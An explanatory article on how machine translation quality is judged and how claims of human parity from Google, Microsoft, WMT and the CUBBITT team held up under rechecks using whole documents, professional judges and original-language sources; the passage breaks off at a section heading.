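# Human parity in machine translation and the evidence from literary texts

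## How do people judge whether a translation is good?

Machine translation (MT) uses software to translate text from one language into another. Since 2016, researchers and companies have announced several times that a system had reached human parity, which roughly means that people compared its output with a professional's work and found no reliable difference. The early announcements were mostly about news articles. Later ones extend to novels, where readers expect a translation to convey a voice as well as information. Most of the evidence comes from people who read translations and gave their opinions, and their answers depend a good deal on how they were asked.

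Machine translation systems have changed twice in that time. Until the mid-2010s, the leading systems were phrase-based. They cut a sentence into short runs of words, looked up likely equivalents in a table learnt from existing translations, and picked the most probable combination. Neural systems then replaced them. These turn the whole sentence into numbers and generate the translation word by word, which gives much smoother prose, but most of the early ones still handled each sentence separately. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word, can take in a whole document along with instructions about it.

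The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main public comparison of translation systems. By 2025, all but one of the outside teams' entries used an LLM, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Translating a whole document in one go was still hard for the smaller models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the test material this way with the paragraph breaks intact, compared with 27% for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

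### Meaning, naturalness and context

Evaluators have long distinguished adequacy, which is how fully a translation keeps the meaning of the source, from fluency, which is how grammatical and natural it reads. For example, the German sentence *Der Hund ist rausgerannt* means "the dog ran outside". Translating it as "The dog stayed inside" would be fluent but inadequate, because the meaning is wrong. "Out has the dog run" keeps the meaning but is unnatural English.

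WMT's first evaluations, in 2006 and 2007, collected separate scores for adequacy and fluency. Later methods mostly ask for one overall score, which leaves the judge to decide how much each quality should count. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) went back to two scores, asking 13 professional translators to rate English–Russian translations for accuracy (their word for adequacy) and fluency. They concluded that the best systems may have overtaken the human translation in accuracy while still trailing it in fluency, a difference that a single score would have hidden. Fluency in this sense is a low standard for fiction, since a paragraph can be natural and grammatical and still have none of the author's style.

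Judgments also depend on how much of the text the judge sees. Sentence-level evaluation presents sentences in isolation, often in random order, while document-level evaluation presents each one within its text. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reprints a Chinese news report about a festival in Hong Kong. The machine translated the festival's name as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A judge who saw only the first sentence would have no reason to object to the name. Pronouns, recurring images and the way a character talks, all common in stories, are also hard to judge from single sentences.

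"Document-level" evaluation can still involve little text. WMT's 2025 test used whole documents, which judges scored in segments of roughly 100 words. For the two language pairs that used the most detailed method, the organisers cut the stories into chunks of at most 12 source sentences to avoid tiring the judges, and treated each chunk as a separate document. A judge working this way cannot notice that a phrase in chapter two echoes one in chapter one.

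### Four ways of asking

In **pairwise ranking**, the judge sees the source text with two translations and says which is better, or calls a tie. Some versions show more than two translations at once. WMT used ranking as its official method from 2008 until 2017. The simplest score is the share of judgements that each side wins. To check that a lead is more than luck, Läubli and colleagues set the ties aside and apply a sign test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven. With many systems, the organisers need a further step, such as TrueSkill, an algorithm first built to rate video-game players. It estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses.

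According to *FiRE* (2026), its judges agreed strongly because choosing between two translations on a stated criterion takes less effort and is less ambiguous than assigning an absolute score. But a ranking doesn't show whether a system won its comparisons narrowly or by a wide margin. The number of pairs also grows quickly as systems are added. Six systems make 15 pairs for every sentence, and 19 systems would make 171.

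**Direct assessment (DA).** Here the judge sees one translation at a time and gives it a score from 0 to 100. In the original WMT version the judge compared it with a human translation of the same sentence and needed to know only the target language. That tends to reward wording that happens to resemble the human version, so later studies showed bilingual judges the source instead. Some judges are stricter than others, and the usual remedy is to standardise each judge's scores:

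z = (score − that judge's average) ÷ that judge's standard deviation

If a strict judge's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and a lenient judge's average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, then a 70 from the first and a 90 from the second both become z = 1, one standard deviation above the judge's own average. A system's result is the average of these z-scores over all its segments. Direct assessment (DA) is quick and cheap, but the scores are noisy and don't identify what was wrong with a translation.

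**Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM).** The MQM judge is a trained specialist who sees the source and the translation and marks every error. Each mark gets a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A minor error is a matter of style, grammar or word choice that could be better. A major one seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read. The judge gives no overall score. A formula supplies it, most simply:

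MQM score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

A perfect translation gets 0. Some versions also vary the weight by category, and some papers drop the minus signs, so that a lower score is better. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tried the method at scale on WMT's 2020 systems, with professional translators who could read the full documents. Their ranking differed substantially from the one WMT's crowd workers had produced.

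Judging a segment in this much detail can cost up to ten times as much as under DA. The core list has 8 categories and 36 subcategories, and Popov and colleagues complain that some of these overlap and others are oddly placed. The formula also doesn't adjust for length, so a passage twice as long with the same density of errors receives twice the penalty.

**Error Span Annotation (ESA).** Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed ESA in *Error Span Annotation* as a cheaper compromise between earlier methods. The judge marks each faulty stretch of text as a minor or major error, without naming a category, and highlights a "missing" tag if the translator left something out. With the marks still in view, the judge then moves a slider from 0 to 100. In the original guidelines, 0 meant that no meaning was preserved, 33 that some was, 66 that most was and there were few grammar mistakes, and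 100 that meaning and grammar were perfect. For a top score, the 2025 guidelines also require the style to match the source. A system's score is the average of its slider values, and the error marks serve mainly to make the judge look carefully before scoring.

In the original English–German trial, ESA judges typically took 34 seconds per paragraph and MQM judges took 49. Each group ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as an earlier, high-quality MQM campaign. WMT adopted ESA in 2024 and used it for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged in 2025.

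In the newest variant, judges compare translations again. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Contrastive ESA*: judges see several translations of a document side by side, then mark the errors in each one and score it. When they saw three translations at once, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and they agreed with one another more closely. WMT (2026) announced a contrastive evaluation for its 2026 campaign. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the resulting release contains 102,060 judged items covering 48 systems, with errors marked as minor or major but not sorted into categories.

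Who judges a translation may matter more than the protocol they follow. Popov and colleagues took English–Russian translations that WMT had already evaluated with ESA and had a better-qualified group re-evaluate them under the same protocol. WMT's judges had marked 0.65 errors per segment, while the new group marked 3.34. Thirteen professional translators, who worked without time pressure and with a finer severity scale, marked 4.66. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment, and almost nine on the literary ones, compared with about half a minute in WMT's campaigns. If WMT's judges missed four errors in five, a good score from them is weak evidence that a translation is free of errors.

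### One passage, two translations

An invented example shows what these methods do with fiction. Suppose a German story contains these three sentences:

> Der Alte setzte sich ans Fenster. Draußen regnete es in Strömen. Den Brief hatte er seit drei Tagen nicht angerührt.

Version A is literal and has no errors:

> The old man sat down at the window. Outside it was raining heavily. He had not touched the letter for three days.

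Version B has more life in it:

> The old man settled himself at the window. Outside, the rain was coming down in sheets. Three days now, and he still hadn't touched the note.

B contains one minor error. It translates *Brief* (letter) as "note", which suggests something shorter, but the reader still knows that a message has lain there for three days.

| Method and judge | Version A | Version B |
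|---|---|---|
| MQM, marking only the slip | 0 | −1 |
| MQM, also marking "raining heavily" as weak style | −1 | −1 |
| ESA, judge finds nothing wrong with A | 100 | 80 |
| ESA, judge finds A flat | 70 | 80 |

Under a plain MQM count, A wins, although it is the duller version. B cannot regain the point it lost, because the formula only subtracts points for errors. A strict judge could make it a tie by marking A's "raining heavily" as a minor style error, since it flattens a German set phrase (literally "raining in streams"). But "raining heavily" is correct, ordinary English, and many judges would not count it as an error.

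The ESA figures follow the tutorial that Kocmi and colleagues gave their judges in 2024. It sets 100 for a faultless sentence, 80 for a sentence with one minor error, and about 70 for a translation that has no wrong words but does not sound very natural. (The example with the minor error is only four words long, so a judge might take off less in a longer passage.) ESA can therefore put B first, but only if the judge considers flatness a defect and lowers the score for it. A judge who has just spent half a minute looking for errors and found none may well give the flat translation 100.

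Something like this may have happened in WMT's 2025 results, where fiction received the highest scores of any kind of text, which surprised the organisers. They offer two explanations. One is that they filtered the news, speech and social media texts for difficulty but had too few stories to filter those too. The other is that judges asked to mark errors may give high scores to translations that have few technical errors but lose the author's voice or are less enjoyable to read.

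In a small analysis in the same findings, a researcher reread nine English–Serbian translations of 40 documents and marked both errors and "rewards", which were passages that departed from the source wording, kept the full meaning and sounded completely natural. The final score subtracted the words in errors and added the words in rewards. Google's GemTrans, which had finished in the middle of the official table, had the most rewarded text at 5.7% of its words, ahead of the human translation at about 4.2%. GemTrans also made many grammatical errors. In the example above, B would lose one word for "note" and could gain four for "coming down in sheets", which would put it ahead of A. This was one person's reading, and WMT's official scores still include no such credit.

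### From scores to winners

A small gap between two systems' average scores might have been reversed with a different set of paragraphs, so WMT compares each pair of systems with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between the two systems' scores on each segment they both translated. It ranks these differences by size, ignoring which system they favour, and then adds up the ranks favouring each system. If the systems were equally good, the two sums should be close. The test gives the probability, p, that equally good systems would produce sums at least as far apart as those observed, and WMT calls a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

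Each system then gets a rank range, which extends up and down from its place in the table of averages until it reaches a significantly different system. A cluster is a group of systems whose ranges overlap with one another but not with those of any system outside the group. The top cluster is the winning cluster.

At the top of the 2025 Czech–Ukrainian table, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 92.9, GPT-4.1 92.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT, a much smaller specialised model, 91.8. Gemini scored significantly higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT, but GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly from either. Their rank ranges are therefore 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. Because each range overlaps the next, all three systems share the winning cluster, so two systems in the same cluster can still differ significantly.

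The lack of a significant difference does not prove that none exists. It may only mean that the judging was too coarse or the sample too small. Popov and colleagues studied eight English–Russian translations. WMT's own scores on the sampled segments put seven of the eight in one cluster and the remaining one in another, while the translators' slower scores on the same segments separated the eight into seven clusters. Claims of parity usually rest on such a null result, so how carefully the translations were scored matters as much as the p-value.

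### Which human translation?

The human translation in the comparison is usually a reference that the organisers commission for the test set. In 2025 professional agencies produced WMT's references, with different agencies for different languages. The translators were asked to write text that reads as if it had been written in the target language. They were not allowed to start from machine output or use translation software. They also had to keep the paragraph breaks and were discouraged from adding explanations. For stories, they were asked to keep each character's way of speaking consistent and preserve the tone.

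WMT loosened these rules for 2026. It encouraged translators to post-edit machine output instead of translating from scratch, and planned no reference for many language pairs. The 2026 data therefore contain two kinds of human entry, and the choice between them may matter a lot. An automatic judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave the post-edited entries an average rank of 1.3 and the from-scratch entries 13.3, but it may rank text higher simply because it resembles machine output.

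For a published translation, a literary translator writes the text, a publisher's editors revise it, and the book is sold under the translator's name. Kocmi and colleagues note in their 2025 findings that WMT's references may contain errors and do not necessarily get the revision that a published literary translation does. The source texts also differ. WMT's English fiction that year was the first two chapters, about 9,900 words in all, of an amateur story from the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own. A system that outscored the reference on this text had outscored an agency's translation, but nobody had compared it with an edited book.

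## Which systems were said to match human translators, and on what evidence?

Five claims made between 2016 and 2020 shaped the debate about parity. All of them concern the neural systems that came before LLMs.

### Google's hedged comparison

Google described its new neural system in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), subtitled "Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation". For each language pair, its researchers drew 500 sentences at random from Wikipedia and news websites. Raters fluent in both languages saw each sentence with translations by Google's existing phrase-based system, the neural system and a bilingual person. They scored each translation from 0, for nonsense, to 6, if it fully preserved the meaning and was grammatically correct.

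The neural system trailed the human translations in all six directions tested. The gap was smallest from French into English (5.34 against 5.40) and largest from English into Chinese (4.59 against 4.99). Google also reported roughly 60% fewer translation errors than the old system had made, but this figure came from the same averages and not from a count of errors. It is the share of the distance between the old system and the human translators that the new system covered:

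(neural − phrase-based) ÷ (human − phrase-based)

For Chinese to English, that is (4.263 − 3.694) ÷ (4.636 − 3.694), or 60%.

The human translations averaged only about 5 out of 6. Google's researchers suggested that this was because some sentences were ambiguous, raters used the scale differently and the translators varied in skill. They also noticed that raters did not always understand a sentence well enough to judge it. In a separate test on 500 English–French sentences from WMT, where the neural system had far less training data, the human translations led by a wider margin, 4.82 to 4.46.

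The researchers worded their claims carefully. They called the human and machine translations "nearly indistinguishable" in some cases, on "relatively simplistic and isolated sentences". They concluded that the system "approaches the accuracy achieved by average bilingual human translators" on some of their test sets. Approaching that accuracy is less than matching it, and an average bilingual may not be a professional translator.

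### Microsoft's claim of parity

Microsoft made a much stronger claim in March 2018. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined human parity in two ways. Under the intuitive definition, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human's. The paper used the second, statistical definition, which requires "no statistically significant difference" between the scores people give the machine's translations of a test set and those they give the corresponding human translations.

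The statistical version is easier to test but also easier to satisfy, because too few scores or careless judging can hide a real difference.

The test set, newstest2017, had been used by WMT the year before and contained about 2,000 sentences from online newspapers. For each round of judging, Microsoft hired 15 bilingual crowd workers, who used direct assessment to compare translations with the Chinese source one sentence at a time. They rated only adequacy, or how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning of the source. Three workers scored each item, and the researchers discarded the scores of anyone who failed to mark down deliberately damaged translations.

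The researchers knew that WMT's reference translation contained errors, so they commissioned two more human versions. Translators produced one from scratch and the other by post-editing Google Translate's output. The workers scored all three human versions along with three experimental Microsoft systems, Combo-4, Combo-5 and Combo-6, each of which chose among candidate translations from six or nine models.

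| Translation | Average score | Average z | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combo-6 | 69.0 | 0.237 | 1 |
| Human, from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 | 1 |
| Combo-5 | 68.9 | 0.216 | 1 |
| Combo-4 | 68.6 | 0.211 | 1 |
| Human, post-edited | 67.3 | 0.141 | 2 |
| Sogou, best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 | −0.094 | 3 |
| WMT's original human reference | 62.1 | −0.115 | 3 |
| Microsoft's public translator | 56.0 | −0.398 | 4 |
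| Google's public translator | 54.1 | −0.468 | 4 |

The clusters come from the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, with significance set at p ≤ 0.05. The test pools two systems' scores, ranks them and checks whether one system's scores rank higher than chance would explain. Each system had at least 1,827 scores. The claim of parity is that Combo-6 and the from-scratch human translation did not differ significantly.

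The choice of test matters a little. Hassan and colleagues referred to a paired test when they defined parity, and WMT now uses one, the signed-rank test. The rank-sum test ignores which sentence a score belongs to. Some sentences are harder than others for everyone, and a paired test removes that variation, so it can usually detect smaller differences.

The figures in the table also combine three rounds in which nearly the same workers scored the same sample of sentences. The team ran one further round on each of three other samples. In all three, the from-scratch human translation had a higher average z than the best Microsoft system, by 0.012, 0.104 and 0.075. None of these gaps was significant, but each round had only a little over 600 scores per system. The researchers did not pool the different samples because that might have distorted the standardised scores. Their data are therefore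 compatible with parity, but also with a small human lead that the separate rounds were too small to confirm.

The result also depended on which human translation was used for comparison. Slator, a news site for the translation industry, pointed out that Sogou's system was not significantly different from WMT's original reference. By Microsoft's definition, Sogou had therefore already reached parity in 2017 with the translation the field used as its standard. Hassan and colleagues attributed the low quality of some references to crowd workers, who often relied on online translation tools or barely knew one of the languages.

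Despite the claim of parity, Combo-6 still made errors. The researchers checked 500 of its sentences and found wrong words in 7.6%, bad grammar in 6.3% and missing words in 5.5%.

### The paper and the announcements

Hassan and colleagues limited their claim of parity to a comparison with a particular set of human translations. They cautioned that parity did not mean the machine outperformed people or made no mistakes, and that the result would not necessarily extend to other subjects or language pairs.

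Microsoft (2018) included some of these limits in its news release, *Microsoft reaches a historic milestone*. It said a system could translate sentences of news "with the same quality and accuracy as a person". Further down, it quoted a manager on the project who called this a "best-case situation" for data and resources, and it noted that the test used the fairly commonplace vocabulary of general news. Tie-Yan Liu, another of the researchers, said that no one knew whether machines would ever translate any text with the "accuracy and lyricism of a human translator". Microsoft also called the judges "bilingual language consultants", which sounds more qualified than the paper's "bilingual crowd workers".

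Microsoft's product blog left out nearly all of this. *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* announced a system that could translate "with the same accuracy as a human from Chinese to English". It mentioned news only when describing the test set and included no caveats. Slator contrasted this with Google's phrase "nearly indistinguishable", which had appeared on page 18 of a technical paper. Within a day, Slator reported, TechCrunch, ZDNet and others had taken Microsoft's claim at face value. Readers who then tried the ordinary Microsoft translator were probably using a system much closer to the one that scored 56.0 than to Combo-6.

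### "Super-human" results at WMT

Later in 2018, WMT's organisers entered the human reference translation in the competition as if it were another system, in a pilot limited to English to Czech (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2018, *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*). Seventeen judges scored translations of isolated news sentences by direct assessment against the English source. CUNI-Transformer, from Charles University in Prague, averaged 84.4, the University of Edinburgh's system 79.8 and the human translation 78.6. Only CUNI-Transformer's lead over the human translation was statistically significant.

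The organisers warned that conclusions of human parity or superiority "should be avoided". Judges had complained of badly formed sentences in the human reference. They had also seen no surrounding text, so translators got no credit for handling links between sentences well. Each entry had received an average of 429 scores, well short of the recommended 1,500. Half of the English source sentences were themselves translations from Czech. The developers' own paper, *English-Czech Systems in WMT19* (2019), also limited the comparison with professionals to average quality "measured on isolated sentences".

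By 2019 other researchers had shown that such results weakened when judges could read whole documents, and WMT changed its method. Judges now went through a document in order and scored each sentence in its context. Barrault, Bojar and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)*, considered this design, with roughly 2,000 scores per entry in the larger language pairs, strong enough to support statements about parity. They listed nine directions:

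- From English to German, Facebook's system achieved "super-human translation performance", and several others tied with the human translation.
- From German to English, many systems tied with the human translation. From English to Russian, Facebook's did.
- From English to Chinese, Czech, Finnish, Gujarati, Kazakh and Lithuanian, the human translation beat every system. In Finnish it averaged 94.8, against 82.6 for the best machine.

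The super-human result was narrow. Facebook's system and the human translation had the same raw average, 90.3, and Facebook led only after standardisation, with an average z of 0.347 against 0.240. That can happen if stricter judges scored more of Facebook's output, but the result then depends on how well standardisation corrected for their strictness. Two Microsoft systems had higher raw averages than Facebook's (93.0 and 92.6) but lower z-scores. Barrault and colleagues noted this mismatch and wrote that the signs of parity "should not be overvalued".

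In *Facebook AI leads in 2019 WMT international machine translation competition*, Facebook AI (2019) announced its victory without the warning. It said that the organisers had declared its translations superhuman, "meaning that human evaluators preferred them over translations done by human experts". WMT's judges had scored documents from one system or human translator at a time, and the ranking came from the averages, so they had not stated a preference between the two. The system, described in *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission* (Ng, Yee and colleagues, 2019), did officially come first in all four translation directions it entered.

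### CUBBITT, with meaning and fluency scored separately

The Prague team tested its 2018 translations again under harder conditions in *Transforming machine translation* (Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, 2020), published in *Nature Communications*. The team renamed the system, CUNI-Transformer, as CUBBITT. The new test used only articles first written in English, which removed one of WMT's concerns. Judges saw the human and machine versions side by side, without knowing which was which, and could read the whole source article. They scored ten consecutive sentences from each of 53 news articles, or the whole article if it was shorter, for adequacy, fluency and overall quality on scales from 0 to 10.

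The judges included six professional translators with at least eight years' experience and six non-professionals with excellent English. A seventh non-professional failed a quality check. The table gives the share of sentences on which each side scored higher; the rest were ties.

| Judges | Quality | CUBBITT better | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-professionals | Adequacy | 52% | 26% |
| Non-professionals | Fluency | 26% | 48% |
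| Non-professionals | Overall | 41% | 38% |
| Professional translators | Adequacy | 49% | 33% |
| Professional translators | Fluency | 23% | 64% |
| Professional translators | Overall | 32% | 56% |

Every difference was significant except the non-professionals' overall verdict. Both groups thought the machine kept the meaning better and the human version read better. They disagreed about the overall winner, apparently because the professionals gave fluency more weight. An experimenter who asked only for an overall score would have reported parity using non-professionals and a clear human win using professionals.

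The machine's advantage in adequacy is the most surprising part, but some of its lead in 2018 may have reflected how the agency's translators understood their job. CUBBITT added, omitted or altered meaning less often than they did, though it made more errors from ignoring the surrounding text, which affected 11.7% of its sentences and 5.2% of the human ones. For WMT 2019, the organisers told the translation agency not to add or remove information, and that year the human translation scored 91.2 to CUBBITT's 86.9. The texts and the scoring were different too, so the instruction may not account for the change.

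Popel and colleagues also ran what they called a Translation Turing test. Volunteers read 100 unconnected English sentences, each with one Czech translation, and guessed whether a person or a machine had produced the translation, as a person had in about half the cases. Of the 16 people who saw Google Translate's output mixed with human work, 15 could tell the two apart to a statistically significant degree. Of the 15 who saw CUBBITT's output mixed with human work, only six could. The nine who could not included three professional translators.

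The nine were not necessarily guessing. In the Google group, one person answered 61% correctly, a result that was still not statistically significant. In the CUBBITT group, even the least successful participant got 56% right. One person guessing at random would do that well about one time in seven, but 15 people guessing would almost never all do so. As a group, the participants could tell machine translations from human ones, though most of them were wrong on many sentences. They also saw only single sentences, so they could not notice the errors of context that CUBBITT made more often than human translators did.

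### News, and no literature

| Claim | Text and direction | Judges | Unit judged | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* | Wikipedia and news; English to and from French, Spanish and Chinese | Bilingual raters | Single sentences, translations side by side | Translations by bilingual people |
| Hassan and colleagues | News; Chinese to English | 15 bilingual crowd workers per round | Single sentences | New translation, commissioned from scratch |
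| Bojar and colleagues | News; English to Czech | 17 WMT judges | Single sentences | WMT's agency reference |
| Barrault and colleagues | News; English to German | WMT's judges | Sentences in document context | WMT's commissioned reference |
| Popel and colleagues, quality scores | News; English to Czech | Professional translators and non-professionals | Sentences, with the whole article available | WMT's 2018 agency reference |
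| Popel and colleagues, Turing test | News; English to Czech | 15 volunteers for CUBBITT | Single sentences | WMT's 2018 agency reference |

Apart from Google's Wikipedia sentences, these tests used only news, with no fiction or poetry. The human translators also had less freedom than a translator of novels needs. For 2019, WMT asked its agencies to translate "as literally as possible" while keeping the language fluent, and to avoid merging sentences.

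The closest these studies came to literature was a breakdown of CUBBITT's results by subject. The system did best on business and politics and worst on entertainment and art, though 53 articles divided among seven subjects can only suggest a pattern. The entertainment and art texts were articles about films and buildings, not works of art. Fiction made up 9% of the sentences in the translated text that CUBBITT learned from, but the researchers ran their human evaluations only on news. They argued that news readers might accept less fluency in exchange for more accurate meaning, while in artistic writing fluency was "clearly of utmost importance". Their professional judges also preferred the human version most strongly on fluency, by 64% to 23%. Claims of parity for novels came later and rest on separate tests.

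## Why did the first parity results fail when they were rechecked?

When Microsoft claimed parity in 2018, it released its translations and scores, so other researchers could judge the same texts again. Two teams did so later that year, and both found the human translation better. They changed several things about the test at once, and later studies help show how much each change mattered.

### Single sentences and whole articles

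Microsoft's judges had scored sentences in isolation. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether this had hidden some of the machine's errors. They hired eight professional translators and showed them pairs of translations. One was by Microsoft's system Combo-6, and the other was the human translation, made from scratch, that had tied with it. Each translator compared versions of 50 whole news articles and 104 single sentences. Four could read the Chinese source and chose the version that expressed its meaning better. The other four saw only the English and chose the better text.

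| Question | Text shown | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning | Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Quality of English | Single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Quality of English | Whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The professionals had no significant preference when they judged the meaning of single sentences, which matches Microsoft's result. When they judged the meaning of whole articles, they significantly preferred the human version. They preferred the English of the human version whether they read single sentences or whole articles. The main difference with whole articles was that the machine won fewer of these comparisons and more ended in ties.

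Combo-6 translated each sentence separately, so names could change within an article, as the Hong Kong festival's did. In another article, it translated one app's name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Läubli and colleagues reported in their 2020 recommendations that, in an article about Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter, it used "his family" and then "their hard work".

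The experiment was small. The researchers discarded half of the single-sentence judgements because the translators who made them had also read some of the same sentences within full articles. That left two translators judging sentences for meaning and four judging articles, so part of the shift could come from differences between the translators, although the researchers saw the same tendency within individual translators. The translators also disagreed often. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.13 to 0.32.

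### Chinese that began as English

Half of the 2,001 sentences in Microsoft's test set came from English-language news. WMT had commissioned Chinese translations of these sentences so that one test set could be used in both directions. Microsoft's translators and systems then translated this Chinese back into English.

Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than text originally written in the same language, and it often keeps traces of the source text. Researchers call these features translationese. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found signs of it in the test set. In samples of equal length, the ratio of different words to total words was 13% higher in the original Chinese than in the translated Chinese.

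One recheck tested the suspicion that the simpler sentences favoured the machine. Five bilingual judges ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences. They worked through each article in order and could see the source sentences before and after the current one. For sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher than Microsoft's on the TrueSkill scale (1.94 to 1.20). For sentences originally written in English, Microsoft's scored higher (1.06 to 0.77), but the difference was not significant.

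Microsoft's own data contain the same pattern. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, split the scores from the original parity test by the language in which each sentence began:

| Source sentences | Human, from scratch | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Began in Chinese | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| Began in English | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both together | 68.5 | 69.0 |

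The overall tie came from averaging a human lead on sentences originally written in Chinese with a machine lead on the others. Using all of Microsoft's rounds of scoring, Toral and colleagues found that the human lead was about 5 points and was significant when they analysed the Chinese originals alone.

Simpler sources may not be the whole explanation, because the human translations of these sentences were also poor. One English original was "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). It had been translated into Chinese, and the human translation back into English read "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". The machine translation was "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", and both professional judges preferred it. Toral and colleagues suspected that the human translations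 came from inexperienced translators, or from someone carelessly correcting machine output.

Translated sources also affected scores in languages other than Chinese. In an earlier version of their paper, *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019), Graham, Haddow and Koehn looked at every system in WMT's 2017 and 2018 news tasks. Nearly all scored higher on sources that were translations. The average gain ranged from 1.65 points for Russian to English to 18.04 for English to Latvian. Competing systems mostly gained together, so their ranking changed little. But a human translator in the same comparison may gain less. In Microsoft's test, the human translation gained 2.9 points, while Combo-6 gained 9.5.

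### Professional translators and other judges

Two of the five judges in Toral and colleagues' study were professional translators, and the other three were researchers in language technology. On the texts originally written in Chinese, the professionals scored the human translation well above Microsoft's, at 2.25 to 1.20. The researchers' scores were 1.32 and 0.94, and the difference was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13 for the researchers. But both groups were very small, and they also differed in native language. All three researchers were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the two translators was a native speaker of English.

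Freitag and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2021. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the same WMT 2020 translations from 0 to 6, with the source and the full document available. A separate group of six professionals for each language pair marked errors using MQM. The table shows two human translations from Chinese to English and two of the eight machine translations, with ranks in brackets. A lower MQM score is better.

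| Translation | WMT's rank | Crowd workers | Professionals | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | none | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human B | 9 of 9 | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| THUNLP | 8 | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |

WMT's crowd workers compared each translation with a human reference and did not see the Chinese source, which may help explain why Human B came last. The crowd workers Freitag and colleagues hired did see the source and still placed Human B seventh of ten, while professionals using the same scale placed it second. This comparison is better evidence for the effect of expertise than the five-person study, although three professionals scored each segment and only one crowd worker did.

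For English to German, WMT's judges were a mix of researchers and translators, who ranked one human translation first and another fourth. The professionals placed all three human translations above all seven machines. For the third, linguists had paraphrased an existing translation as heavily as they could, changing words and sentence structures. WMT's judges ranked it last of the ten, while the professionals ranked it third and gave it an MQM penalty of 1.41, against 2.02 for the best machine. Freitag and colleagues concluded that less expert judges favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. If so, such judges would be a poor choice for fiction, where a good translator often has reason to depart from the source's wording.

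Crowd workers have produced similar results more recently. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) asked them to compare German–English translations from WMT 2022 with a reference translation. A second human translation scored below every machine system, whether the workers read the translations or listened to them. But these workers could not see the German either, so they may have marked the human version down just because it differed from the reference.

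### A different human translation

Läubli and colleagues ordered a second translation of the Chinese articles from another agency to find out how much the parity result depended on the first agency's work. The new translation included a final check by a native English speaker. Professional translators then compared whole articles, as in the 2018 experiment.

The second human translation beat Combo-6 on fluency by 61% to 18%, but its lead on meaning, 50% to 41%, was not significant. When the judges compared the two human versions directly, they preferred the first for meaning by 64% to 27%. The same machine output therefore lost to one professional translation on meaning but was not significantly worse than the other.

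One of the researchers, who is bilingual, then checked 150 sentences without knowing where each translation came from. The table gives the number of sentences with each kind of error.

| Error | First human | Second human | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing content | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The second agency's editing seems to have improved the English but lost some of the content. One report said that executives at the retailer Suning had recently been meeting with Apple, and the agency's version left out "recently". By this one person's count, even the better human translation had an error in more than half of its sentences.

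Läubli and colleagues drew five recommendations from these experiments:

1. Choose professional translators as judges, because others overlook finer differences.
2. Evaluate documents, since errors of consistency do not show in single sentences.
3. Evaluate fluency as well as adequacy. The human lead was clearest when judges saw only the English.
4. Avoid heavy editing of the reference for fluency, which can make it less accurate.
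5. Use source texts that began in the source language.

They acknowledged that their evidence came from a handful of judges, one language direction and one kind of text. The fourth recommendation is also hard to apply to novels, because publishers' editors revise translations partly to make them read well. Anyone who uses a published translation of a novel as the benchmark has to accept that some of its departures from the source are deliberate.

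### The WMT 2019 claims

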